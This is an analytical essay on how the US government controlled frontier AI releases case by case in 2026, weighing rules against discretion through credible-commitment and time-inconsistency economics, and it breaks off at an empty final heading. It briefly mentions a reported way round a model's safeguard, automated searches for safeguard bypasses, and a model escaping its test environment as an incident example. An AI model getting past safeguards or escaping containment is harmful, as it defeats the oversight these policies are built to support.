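# Rules versus discretion in frontier AI oversight, and the problem of credible commitment

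## What frontier AI oversight decides, and what rules, discretion and commitment mean

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, so a model can be in the category one year and out of it the next. They can write software, search for security flaws and carry out long tasks on a computer. Three American companies, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, lead the field, according to *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, a 2026 article from the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank that wants Congress to step in. Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia are also building frontier models, as are Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot AI.

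Governments oversee frontier AI companies because their models can do harm on a large scale. A criminal might use one to hack a bank or get help with a biological weapon, and a model may also act in ways its developer never intended. But keeping a model off the market has drawbacks too, because the same ability that lets an intruder find a flaw in a hospital's software lets the hospital find and repair it.

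A government can oversee frontier AI developers by publishing fixed requirements in advance and checking that companies meet them, or by letting officials judge each model as it arrives. Lawyers and economists have argued for decades over this choice between rules and discretion, in fields as different as speed limits and interest rates. The choice became a practical question for AI in 2026, when the US government began to intervene in individual model releases under criteria that it kept from the public. Much of the argument is about whether companies can rely on the government's promises, because a company has more reason to spend money on safety if it trusts the government to treat safe models better than unsafe ones.

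### What overseers decide

Overseers decide whether a developer may release a model, to whom, after what tests, and what happens if something goes wrong.

A developer can release a model to everyone, give it to a few chosen organisations, or publish its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) so that anyone can run a copy. An overseer may accept one of these and refuse another. President Trump's Executive Order 14409 of June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), is largely about who gets access. Developers can volunteer to give the federal government access to a model for up to 30 days before other "trusted partners" receive it, and can work with officials to choose those partners. The stated purpose is to strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure, and early access gives defenders a head start over attackers. By July,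 *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) described an administration that dictated which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

Tests supply much of the evidence for these decisions. For example, an evaluator might release a model into a simulated company network and record how far it gets. Under the executive order, federal agencies develop a classified benchmark of this kind, and the Director of the National Security Agency determines what counts as a "covered frontier model". The president stated in the order that nothing in its section on frontier models authorizes a mandatory license.

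After an incident, such as a model breaking out of its test environment, an overseer may demand a report, impose a fine or order the developer to withdraw the model. In *From Principles to Rules*, Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) distinguish these measures, which punish past conduct, from those that apply in advance, namely licenses, compulsory insurance or a duty to submit a safety case (a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough). They expect governments to need a combination.

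### What safety investment is, and why a developer cannot get it back

Safety investment is the money and staff a developer devotes, and the delays and lost sales it accepts, to make a model less likely to cause harm. It includes testing for dangerous abilities, building safeguards against misuse, protecting the weights from theft, and holding a model back until this work is done. Schuett and colleagues would add outside scrutiny and internal risk management, such as a board risk committee.

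OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) gives a rare public account of what safety precautions require of a developer. It followed a security incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and early signs that OpenAI's forthcoming Astra model might reach "Critical", a threshold on the company's own scale of cyberattack ability. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy, and kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer. Engineers rebuilt the research environment so that code written by a model would run in isolation, and many experiments stayed paused until they could move to the new systems. OpenAI also extended its automatic monitoring, which it estimated to need roughly 20% of the computing power that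 the monitored models use to run. OpenAI has an interest in appearing careful about safety, but the training pause and the extra computing are concrete burdens.

The developer cannot recover most of this money and time once it is spent. Customers who went to a rival during a two-week delay may stay there, and tests of one model's behaviour reveal only so much about the next. The isolated environments and monitoring software can be used for later models, and the engineers keep what they have learned. But these are worth much less outside frontier AI, so a developer could not sell them to cover its losses if the government rejected its model. Economists call such costs sunk. The developer can still walk away before it spends, but afterwards, whether the spending was worthwhile depends partly on what officials do.

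### Rules, standards and discretion

Law and economics usually starts from Kaplow's *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), which distinguishes rules from standards by when their content is decided. Lawmakers decide the content of a rule before people act, while an adjudicator such as a judge decides the content of a standard afterwards, when applying a general phrase to what someone has done. A limit of 70 miles per hour is a rule. "Drive at a reasonable speed" is a standard, and a driver learns exactly what it required only when a court decides the case.

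Kaplow treats the amount of detail in a law as separate from whether it is a rule or a standard, though people often take rules to be simple and standards to be complicated. He returns to the point in *General Characteristics of Rules* (2012). A ban on all frontier models would be a crude rule and a fifty-page testing protocol an intricate one, but both would be rules because lawmakers would have settled them in advance.

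Discretion is the power to decide each case as it arises, using one's own judgement. It constrains the decider less than a standard does. A judge who applies the standard of "reasonable speed" has to work with a stated criterion and usually with earlier decisions, whereas an official with full discretion may have neither.

A rule might bar developers from releasing any model that scores above 60 out of 100 on a published test of cyberattack ability. A developer could run the test itself months before release, see how its model scores, and decide whether a further safeguard is worth buying. But the score is an imperfect measure of danger. A model that scores 58 may be very useful to criminals, while one that scores 63 may be harmless because the developer sells it only to vetted hospitals. If the rule instead barred any release that officials judge unsafe, officials could stop the first model,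 allow the second, and act on abilities that nobody had thought to write a test for, but developers would have to guess what officials would decide.

Between these two lie many intermediate forms:

| Requirement | When it receives its content | What the developer knows while still spending on safety |
|---|---|---|
| No release above a score of 60 | Before training | Whether the model passes, as soon as the developer runs the test |
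| No release above 60 unless safeguards make the model safe | Partly before training, partly at review | The score, but not whether officials will accept the safeguards |
| No release without reasonable care against serious harm | At review, with earlier decisions as a guide | Whatever earlier cases suggest |
| No release that officials judge unsafe | At review | Its own guess about the officials |

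Which form is cheapest? Kaplow's answer starts from two costs that pull in opposite directions: rules typically cost more to write, and standards tend to cost more to interpret and apply. Call the cost of writing W and the cost of applying the law to one case A. Over n cases, a rule is cheaper overall than a standard when

n × (A for the standard − A for the rule) > W for the rule − W for the standard.

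The effort of writing a rule is easier to justify when the rule applies to many cases. Millions of people drive every day, so setting a speed limit is clearly worth the effort. Frontier AI has few developers, each with a few major releases a year, and a rule for them may need rewriting whenever the tests go out of date. On these grounds alone, a standard looks attractive.

However, Kaplow also argues that people are more likely to follow the law when they can easily find out what it requires, which favours rules. If the purpose of oversight is to get developers to spend on safety before release, a requirement they can read beforehand has an advantage that the calculation above leaves out.

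For an AI company choosing how much to spend on safety, case-by-case approval of releases works like a standard in Kaplow's sense, because officials decide what the law requires only after the company has spent the money. Officials do approve or block a release before it happens, but the conduct that matters here is the safety spending, which comes earlier.

Schuett and colleagues describe a range of requirements, from precise rules to broad principles such as "frontier AI systems should be safe and secure". Companies interpret the principles for themselves, and regulators then assess whether they have complied. The paper recommends starting mostly with principles under close supervision and moving towards rules as knowledge improves, since rules go out of date quickly and can encourage box-ticking. This advice assumes, among other things, that frontier developers can handle regulatory uncertainty,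 which anyone who thinks unpredictable officials discourage safety spending has reason to question. Schuett and colleagues acknowledge that readers who reject their assumptions might prefer more rules.

### Credible commitment and three promises that can fail

A credible commitment is a promise or threat that others expect the maker to keep, because breaking it would harm the maker or be impossible. Sincerity alone does not make a promise credible, because a minister who means it may still face different pressures next year, or lose office to someone who never made it.

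North and Weingast (1989), in *Constitutions and Commitment*, made the classic case for why credible commitment matters to investors, using the limits that Parliament placed on the Crown in seventeenth-century England. They argued that a rule the sovereign can easily revise has quite different effects from an identically worded rule the sovereign cannot change. The more likely a ruler is to change property rights for their own benefit, the less investors can expect to earn and the less reason they have to invest. Limits on government do not always solve this problem. Stasavage (2002), in *Credible commitment in early modern Europe*, found that adding people who can veto a change may improve credibility, depending on the structure of partisan interests in the society.

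Safety spending on a frontier model resembles the investments that North and Weingast had in mind, and three separate promises bear on it.

The government threatens to block unsafe models. A developer may doubt the threat, because by the time officials see a finished model, customers are waiting for it and foreign rivals are building their own. Officials who intended to be strict may then prefer to let the model through, a problem economists call time inconsistency.

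The government also promises, at least by implication, to let safe models through. Officials break this promise if they hold up a model that meets every requirement they had announced, or raise the requirements after the developer has spent money meeting the old ones. This hurts careful developers. The government has to keep both promises, because developers benefit from spending on safety only when officials treat safe models better than unsafe ones. They gain nothing from caution if officials let every model through or may stop any model, however safe.

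The remaining promise is the one a firm makes to the public. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework, which explains how its safety practices fit California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and a European Union code of practice. The company noted that its older Preparedness Framework includes internal practices beyond what current law requires. Whether those practices continue depends largely on OpenAI, and outsiders have limited means of checking them.

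### Six tests for an oversight arrangement

Most real arrangements combine rules and discretion, so those two labels are too coarse for comparing them. Six questions allow a finer comparison, and they apply equally to an executive order, a statute or an agency's internal handbook.

1. Who decides? An arrangement passes if the decision belongs to an office or panel with a set procedure, so that a successor with the same file would probably reach the same answer. It fails if the answer hangs on the views of one person, or on who has that person's ear.

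2. Has the government published the criteria? US officials finished a framework for testing frontier models in August 2026 but did not release it, as CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). In October Adam Conner, who also wrote the Center for American Progress article, still counted the models it covers among the unknowns in *The Many Open Questions* (2026). Some secrecy is defensible, since a developer could train a model on the exact questions of a published test. A government can withhold the questions and still publish the threshold and the procedure.

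3. Do officials give reasons? A developer that receives a bare refusal does not know what to repair, and its competitors learn nothing either. Reasoned decisions can accumulate until they work almost like a published standard.

4. Can the developer appeal to someone independent of the decider? Executive Order 14409 includes a clause under which it creates no right that anyone could enforce in court against the government. Presidents routinely attach this clause to their orders, and developers keep whatever rights other laws give them. The order itself, though, gives them nothing to sue on.

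5. Who can change the criteria, and how fast? A president can replace an executive order with a signature, as Trump did when he revoked President Biden's 2023 order on AI. Changing a statute takes a legislature. Slow change makes criteria easier to rely on, and also leaves bad ones in place for longer.

6. Can the outcome depend on which firm is asking? The Center for American Progress imagines a president who blocks one company's model and passes a competitor's in which the president's family has invested. Unequal treatment can also begin before any decision: Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reported that the big companies had read the unpublished US framework while the government had largely left open-source developers out. An arrangement fails this test if favouritism is possible, whether or not anyone has shown that it happened.

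Discretion is personalized when the decision could change with the official or the applicant while the facts about the model stayed the same. This differs from secrecy, because a panel that publishes nothing might still treat every applicant alike, and an official might publish well-written reasons for favouring a friend. Published criteria, reasons and appeals do, however, make favouritism harder to hide.

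Personalized discretion can still produce the right decision. The Center for American Progress, though alarmed, accepts that the government's action against Anthropic's Mythos model in June 2026 may have been legitimate, and that another administration might have done the same. But if officials publish neither criteria nor reasons, the next developer has little way of telling whether the government objected to the model or to Anthropic itself.

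## How the US government controlled frontier model releases case by case in 2026

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government. Cloud companies were to report foreign customers who trained such models on their machines. The Center for American Progress counts these as the order's two main sets of regulations and considers both small compared with what the next administration built. Trump campaigned on repealing the order and revoked it on the day he returned to office in January 2025. For more than a year afterwards, his administration resisted proposals that looked likely to slow AI companies down, according to the legal news service Mondaq.

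In April 2026, Anthropic announced a model called Mythos but shared it with only a few organisations, warning that its ability to find security flaws made wider release too risky (Fortune, 2026). By early May, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched it, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026), and the White House was considering an order that would give the government early access to such models.

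### A dispute with the Pentagon

By then the government was already in a separate dispute with Anthropic. Early in 2026 talks broke down over how the Defense Department could use the company's AI in classified settings, where Anthropic wanted extra limits on military use. In March the department declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk". Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026) describes that label as usually reserved for foreign adversaries. Other frontier companies signed deals with the Pentagon. OpenAI signed a contract for classified work a day after the government moved against Anthropic, according to the Center for American Progress.

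Different parts of the government took conflicting positions on Anthropic. About two months after the designation, the White House was writing guidance that would let agencies bypass it and use the company's newer models. Yet in August the administration was still fighting in federal courts to designate Anthropic a danger to the country's supply chain.

### An order put off, then signed

Trump was due to sign the new AI order on May 21 but called off the signing. Gizmodo's *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* printed the unsigned draft, whose instructions on civilian cyber defence match the later order almost word for word. The difficult issue was how long the government could hold a model before others got it. Officials first planned on 90 days. According to press reports cited in Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State*, cutting this to 30 was critical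 to winning over a sceptical industry.

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, which gave agencies 60 days to build the review system. Under the text in the Federal Register, a developer can ask while a model is still in training whether it will be covered. The Director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides from the classified test, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and others. If the model is covered, the developer may offer the 30 days of early access. Only hacking ability counts towards the threshold, so a model that could help design a pathogen but was poor at hacking would not be covered.

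Just Security points out that Trump's order doesn't define a trusted partner, limit how long partners keep their early access, or set terms on which anyone else gets the model. The 30 days come before the release to partners, although many press reports treated them as a countdown to public release.

The order also told the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse within 30 days to coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of patches. The clearinghouse became important in July for a different reason.

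Trump invoked no statute and disclaimed any power to require licenses. Just Security argued that he had little choice, because courts would quickly block a compulsory permit system without a statute behind it. Ten days after the signing, the Commerce Department identified a statute it could rely on.

### Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 9 to July 1

On June 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are the same underlying model. Fable 5 went to the public with strong safeguards, while Mythos 5, with fewer, went to a small group of organisations that defend computer systems. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company moved staff from other teams in the month before launch to double the number of researchers and engineers working on the cyber safeguards. The company also says it set the automatic filters to miss fewer dangerous requests, knowing that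 they would block many harmless ones and annoy customers.

At 5:21 pm on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring a license before any foreign person, anywhere in the world, could use either model. The requirement covered Anthropic's own foreign employees inside the United States. The company had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane in *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). Lutnick threatened criminal charges if it did not, according to Bloomberg reporting cited in PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models*. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

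Amazon researchers had reported a way round one of Fable 5's safeguards. An administration official told Axios that the report had alarmed the government and that officials had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release (*Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI*, 2026). The official said the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences, perhaps for a few weeks. Lutnick gave another reason in the letter itself, citing a risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would get hold of the models, according to Reuters, which saw a copy (*US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*).

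These reasons are compatible, but each implies a different remedy. A developer can repair a weak safeguard and address the risk of diversion by vetting its customers, but it can only wait for the government to prepare its networks. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, published that night, that the letter gave no specific details of the concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence.

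Anthropic also disputed the danger. It found in its tests that several weaker models, including some from competitors, could produce the same results without anyone bypassing a safeguard. It argued that applying the same standard to everyone would halt nearly all new releases. Anthropic had a strong commercial reason to say this, and outsiders cannot check the government's side because officials did not publish their evidence. But Anthropic had some independent support. Spencer Fane reports that more than 80 cybersecurity executives signed an open letter calling the threat overstated.

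Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets the Commerce Department tell one company that it needs a license without first publishing a rule. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, identifies two legal grounds in the letter: a power under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 to set interim controls on emerging technologies, and a regulation on sales that might end up with foreign military intelligence. The department had never before treated an AI model itself as controlled technology. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which were still on its website in June 2026, it had also told industry that letting someone use software remotely is not an export. A careful developer that read those opinions before launch would have concluded that it could offer a model over the internet to customers abroad without a license.

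Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported capabilities gave the finding of risk some basis in the public record. But it finds no precedent for using those grounds to require a license for every foreign person in every country. An Anthropic customer with staff in Canada sued to have the directive struck down, arguing in part that it exceeded the government's statutory authority. On June 18, Rep. Liccardo's office asked in its *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026) whether the department had followed the interagency and public notice process that the act requires before it controls an emerging technology.

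Lutnick lifted the controls in two stages. On June 26 he wrote again, exempting a list of approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign staff from the license requirement for Mythos 5. He credited "significant progress" in the talks, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Quartz (2026) put the number of organisations at roughly 100. Fable 5, the version with stronger safeguards, remained unavailable. On June 30 Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models, and Anthropic restored public access to Fable 5 the next day.

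Anthropic gave something in return. Lutnick recorded three commitments: to detect and address security risks proactively, to work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and to tell the government about malicious activity. Anthropic described its side in more detail:

- It will give government partners early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, with staff to help run the tests.
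- It will notify officials quickly when someone finds a significant way round a safeguard, and share its threat reports with them before publication.
- It will set up teams for joint research and reserve computing power for government testing.
- It will work towards a shared voluntary standard for all frontier developers.

Anthropic also trained a new filter, which it says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, though it also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding. According to Anthropic, testers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If so, the government's own specialists thought well of the safeguards in place when the Commerce Secretary shut the models down.

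Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the license requirement "should circumstances change or should Anthropic fail to adhere to its commitments." Spencer Fane found that Lutnick's letter gives no criteria for deciding whether either has happened and does not provide for notice, a hearing or an appeal. The commitments bind only Anthropic, and their exact terms remain undisclosed.

### GPT-5.6 and the approved lists

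By June 25, before OpenAI launched GPT-5.6, two White House offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, had asked the company to limit the model to a small set of government-approved partners. It was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before release, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026).

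OpenAI had planned a broad launch of GPT‑5.6 Sol, but on June 26 it released the model to only about 20 organisations. The list was not public and organisations could not apply to join it, the law firm Steptoe noted in *The Weekly Inference*. OpenAI reported in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that the model did not reach "Critical" on the company's own scale of cyberattack ability. It had also used more than 700,000 hours of computing, measured on Nvidia's A100 chip, to search automatically for ways round the model's safeguards. OpenAI called the restriction a short-term step and wrote that such a process should not "become the long-term default", because it kept good tools from defenders as well as from everyone else. The administration cleared a broad launch on July 8, and OpenAI launched the model the next day.

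OpenAI's restricted period lasted 13 days and Anthropic's shutdown lasted 18, both shorter than the 30 days of access in the executive order. The industry had apparently been willing to accept delays this long in June, but neither company could have looked up beforehand whether it would face a delay or what would end it.

In mid-July CNBC reported that the government was also taking over the lists of early users, a story that Constantin and Quartz both relayed. Under a programme called Gold Eagle, which appears to have grown out of the clearinghouse in the executive order, Anthropic and OpenAI would need government approval before bringing partners into any launch. Until then, each company had run its own scheme, Project Glasswing at Anthropic and Daybreak at OpenAI. A White House official denied that the administration approves releases, telling reporters that "decisions on timing and scope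 of releases rest entirely with the companies."

Better evidence emerged in the autumn, when a lawsuit forced the government to list the records it was withholding. Bot Mutiny reviewed that list in *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026). It includes 28 emails and letters to AI labs, dated from June 25 to September 17, which identify trusted partners "cleared for pre-release access" to a covered model. The government says it withheld them because the names came from confidential customer lists that companies had submitted. So the companies seem to have proposed the names, and officials seem to have cleared them. This fits CNBC's account better than the White House denial, but it doesn't show whether officials ever turned anyone down or what would have happened to a company that ignored them.

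### A framework that only companies have read

Officials meanwhile wrote the framework that the order required. The Office of the National Cyber Director reportedly sent a draft to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which returned joint edits, according to Data Privacy + Security Insider. The final version is seven pages long and dated July 31, one day before the deadline.

On August 4 the White House went through its framework for evaluating AI models with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and some smaller companies, and it did not plan to show the framework to anyone else. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a foreign-policy think tank, called this "baffling" (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). Trump had ordered that the hacking test and its threshold be secret, but Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework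 behind closed doors* (2026) pointed out that he had not ordered this for the framework.

Some of the contents leaked. People briefed on the meetings told Axios (*Inside Trump's AI framework*, 2026) that a covered model is one with closed weights, state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, and that "state-of-the-art" has no clear definition. The published order instead bases the threshold on hacking ability and does not exempt models with published weights. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) also reported the exemption. Exempting open models is odd if the worry is a model in the wrong hands, because a developer cannot take published weights back. One possible defence is that the best open models trail the closed ones, so an attacker gains less from them.

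Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reported that smaller labs left out of the discussions were unhappy that they did not know which models the framework covered or who the trusted partners were. By September, Stan reported, a coalition of groups from the left and the right was asking the government to publish the framework.

Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that campaigns against abuses of executive power, had requested the document under the Freedom of Information Act on August 7, and it sued when the government did not provide it. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) announced the suit. The two sides agreed in September to narrow the request to the framework, the terms on which companies join Gold Eagle, the identity of the trusted partners, and the legal authority for all of this.

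On October 30 the government replied that it had found 30 records, totalling 60 pages, and would release none. It argued that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security". To withhold the framework, it also cited a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information and the privilege that protects officials' internal deliberations. The only record it identified on legal authority was a draft executive order of May 24, which includes a discussion with the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel. It listed no document setting out Gold Eagle's terms. The Information, in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, described the response as a refusal to produce key documents despite the September agreement. In early November the framework was still secret, and Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the government's grounds.

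### The government's case

Officials worked this way because they believed that models able to find unknown security flaws and write code to exploit them had arrived before hospitals, banks and federal agencies were ready. Given that belief, the government could reasonably want a few weeks' delay while defenders searched their own systems for flaws, and the delay did last a few weeks.

The government also had little time. Anthropic launched Fable 5 a week after Trump signed the order and almost two months before the framework was due. If officials had already asked for a pause and failed to get one, writing a general rule and taking public comments would have been pointless, because the public would have been using the model throughout.

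Congress had passed no statute that let the executive branch pause an unsafe model, but export controls carried penalties and could take effect the same evening. Mayer Brown doubts the legal theory but describes the department as using the tools at its disposal. As a middle course, the firm suggests, the department could have identified the technical features that concerned it and published a control on any model with those features. Existing regulations already have a category for such controls.

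Some of the secrecy is justified, because developers could train models on a published test and a list of companies with early access to Mythos would interest foreign spies. The administration also did not want a formal licensing system. David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, got the disclaimer into the order to avoid what he regarded as regulatory capture, meaning regulation that ends up serving the biggest companies. Competition with China was another argument against licensing. In July the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which came close to the best American models, and Sacks wrote, "This is how you lose the AI race."

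These arguments support what the government did on June 12 much better than what it did from August onwards. An emergency explains a letter with a 90-minute deadline, but not why a seven-page document is still secret three months later, when the largest developers have read it and three of them helped edit it. Keeping it secret isn't necessary to hide the test questions either, since those are in a separate classified document.

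### Is it a licensing system?

Critics on both left and right call the result licensing under another name. On the right, the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argued on June 26 that the order had in practice created an involuntary approval system. It said that nobody knew the requirements, and that even the administration did not seem to know what would make it comfortable with releasing a model as capable as Mythos.

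The Center for American Progress uses the phrase "de facto licensing" and worries more about who holds the power. It argues that because the trusted partners are secret, a president could give one political party's national committee early access to a new model before an election and deny it to the other. Just Security expects the largest AI companies to be fairly content with this arrangement. Firms confident of their influence in Washington may prefer a process they can shape in private to a law that binds them, and the framework keeps smaller rivals out of that process.

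The administration says every step except the letter to Anthropic was voluntary, and OpenAI describes its own case that way. Whether they are right depends on what would have happened if OpenAI had refused. After Anthropic did not pause as officials had asked, it received a letter threatening criminal charges. OpenAI received its request less than two weeks later, so officials did not need to repeat the threat. But the June 12 letter to Anthropic followed a specific report about a safeguard, and there was no such report about GPT-5.6, so officials might have accepted a refusal. No frontier developer has publicly refused such a request since.

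Refusing would have been risky, but complying also cost labs money. Dean Ball, an AI policy expert who worked for a time in the Trump administration, wrote that a lab earns its best margins in the few months after a release, before competitors catch up, and that every week of delay cuts into that period (quoted in Willison, 2026).

Despite its complaints in June, Anthropic thinks the government should be able to block unsafe releases, through a process set out in law that is transparent, fair and grounded in technical facts. It wants the same rules for every frontier developer. Those rules would also bind its competitors, which is a reason to treat the proposal as a company's policy preference as well as a principle.

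### The episode on the six tests

| Test | The 2026 record | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides? | The Commerce Secretary for Anthropic and two White House offices for OpenAI; the NSA director has a defined role, but only in deciding which models are covered | Mostly fails |
| Has the government published the criteria? | Neither the threshold nor the framework is public | Fails |
| Do officials give reasons? | Anthropic received a legal ground without technical detail, and the public learned of it from leaks | Mostly fails |
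| Can the developer appeal? | The order and the June 30 letter provide no appeal; a lawsuit is possible | Mostly fails |
| Who can change the criteria, and how fast? | One official reversed a position on remote access that dated from 2009, and withdrew the resulting controls within 18 days | Fails on reliability, passes on speed |
| Can the outcome depend on the firm? | The letters and commitments concerned a single company | Fails |

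The fifth result is the most debatable. Lutnick could lift the controls as quickly as he had imposed them, whereas a statute or formal rule might have kept Fable 5 off the market for much longer. That speed helped Anthropic in late June, though it had hurt the company two weeks earlier.

The record shows that favouritism was possible, but not that it happened. The Pentagon was already in a public fight with Anthropic. Lutnick addressed the June 30 letter to the company's chief compute officer, Tom Brown, rather than its chief executive, Dario Amodei, whom the administration had been attacking. Spencer Fane took this as a sign that the two sides had negotiated around a political problem.

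But OpenAI had a Pentagon contract and no comparable dispute, and the government restricted its model too. The difference in timing could also justify treating the cases differently, since Fable 5 was already in public use when the report about its safeguard arrived, while GPT-5.6 had not launched. Ball, who knows the administration from the inside, could not tell whether the June 12 letter was "lawfare against Anthropic in particular or extreme national-security hawkery."

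## Why a regulator may not enforce the safety standard it announced

If the US government published its criteria for holding back a model, developers would have one less reason to doubt its word, but they could still doubt that it would enforce them. A regulator may fully intend to apply a standard when it announces it, then find, once a developer breaches it, that enforcement would do more harm than good. Economists call this problem time inconsistency and developed the theory of it in the 1970s and 1980s, mainly for taxes and inflation.

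### The flood plain, the patent and the promise of low inflation

The classic statement of this problem is Kydland and Prescott's *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977), one of two joint papers behind their 2004 economics prize (Nobel Prize organisation, 2018). It gives the example of a flood plain where society would be better off if nobody built houses. If people believed the government would not build dams and levees there, they would stay away. But they can see that once houses stand on the plain, protecting them will be the sensible thing to do. So they build houses, and the army's engineers then build the levees. A law against building on the plain would have prevented both.

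With patents, the government is tempted to break a promise. Once someone has invented a product, the public gains most if anyone may copy it, so a government that decided each case afresh would never grant a patent, and few people would spend money on inventing. Governments therefore set the length of a patent before the inventor starts work. AI oversight involves both a threat to block careless models, like the threat in the flood plain example, and a promise to let careful ones through, like a patent.

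A simplified version of Kydland and Prescott's mathematics shows what the late decision leaves out. Let x be what people do first, y the policy that follows, and S(x, y) the resulting welfare of society. An official who decides after people have acted chooses y so that

∂S/∂y = 0.

A government that could fix y beforehand would also count the effect of the expected policy on what people do:

∂S/∂y + (∂S/∂x)(dx/dy) = 0.

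The two conditions agree only if people ignore future policy when they act, or if what they do makes no difference to welfare. Kydland and Prescott stress that the official in the first equation is far-sighted and weighs every future consequence of the decision. But nothing makes later officials consider how people's expectations of them affected what those people did earlier. In the Minneapolis Fed's *The Transformation of Macroeconomic Policy and Research*, Prescott later added that the rules officials would willingly keep at every date are hardly ever the best ones.

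Milton Friedman defended rules because he thought governments know too little about when and how strongly their policies work. Kydland and Prescott later argued for rules even when officials know when and how strongly their policies work and want exactly what the public wants. The St. Louis Fed's *Rules vs. Discretion* explains that a rule can still direct officials to respond differently to different circumstances, as long as they have settled the responses in advance.

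Barro and Gordon (1983), in *Rules, Discretion and Reputation in a Model of Monetary Policy*, put a size on the damage. In their model a government bears a cost in each period of

(a/2)π² − b(π − πᵉ),

where π is inflation, πᵉ is the inflation people expected, a measures how much inflation hurts, and b measures how much the government gains from a surprise, such as a temporary fall in unemployment. If the government takes expectations as given, it does best by choosing π = b/a. People can work this out too, so they expect b/a, and the surprise disappears along with its benefits. The country is left with excess inflation of b/a and nothing to show for it. If b/a is 10%, prices rise by 10% a year and unemployment is no lower than it would have been with stable prices.

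Barro and Gordon then asked whether a government's reputation could do the work of a binding rule. In their main case, people who see the government break its word expect the high rate for one period and then trust it again. The lowest inflation the government will actually stick to is

(b/a) × (1 − q)/(1 + q),

where q, between 0 and 1, is the weight the government gives to the next period compared with the present one. With b/a at 10%, a patient government with q = 0.9 can hold inflation to about 0.5%. An impatient one with q = 0.5 gets only as low as 3.3%.

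### An empty threat to block a model

The same reasoning applies to a safety standard. In an example with invented numbers, releasing a model is worth 100 to society before subtracting expected harm, and 60 of that goes to the developer. Safeguards would cost the developer 30 and reduce the expected harm to other people from 50 to 10. The regulator announces that it will block the model if the developer omits the safeguards.

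| What happens | Society gets | The developer gets |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards, then release | 100 − 10 − 30 = 60 | 60 − 30 = 30 |
| No safeguards, then release | 100 − 50 = 50 | 60 |
| No safeguards, then a block | 0 | 0 |

A developer that believes the threat expects 30 with safeguards and 0 without them, so it pays for the safeguards. But once a model without safeguards exists, releasing it yields 50 to society and blocking it yields nothing, so a regulator that cares about society allows the release. The developer expects this, so it skips the safeguards and gets 60 instead of 30. Society gets 50 instead of 60, even though the regulator made the best choice available when it decided.

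The regulator's threat to block the model is not credible only because the model's expected benefit exceeds its expected harm. If the expected harm without safeguards were 120, release would leave society 20 worse off, so the regulator would block the model and the developer would know it. Time inconsistency therefore weakens standards for moderately dangerous models more than for potentially catastrophic ones, provided officials can tell them apart before release.

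The developer may also be able to add safeguards late. This cuts the expected harm by 40, so if the late work costs less than 40, the regulator does better to hold the model until the work is done than to release it as it stands. The developer has 60 at stake, so it will agree, and skipping the safeguards at first will only have delayed its release. This approach suits some AI safeguards. For example, Anthropic trained and deployed a new filter for Fable 5 within weeks of the June shutdown. But a late repair may cost far more if the problem lies in how the developer trained the model, and no repair can undo the theft of model weights.

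A threat to fine a developer is more credible than a threat to block its model. Blocking a useful model destroys the benefits of release, while a fine only moves money from the developer to the government. A fine of 35 for releasing without safeguards would leave the developer with 25, less than the 30 it earns by being careful, and society would lose nothing when the regulator collected it. But the developer must be able to pay, and a legislature must have authorised the fine. In June 2026, federal officials had no statute authorising fines for unsafe models, so they used export controls, which took the model away from everyone.

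### When a reputation is enough

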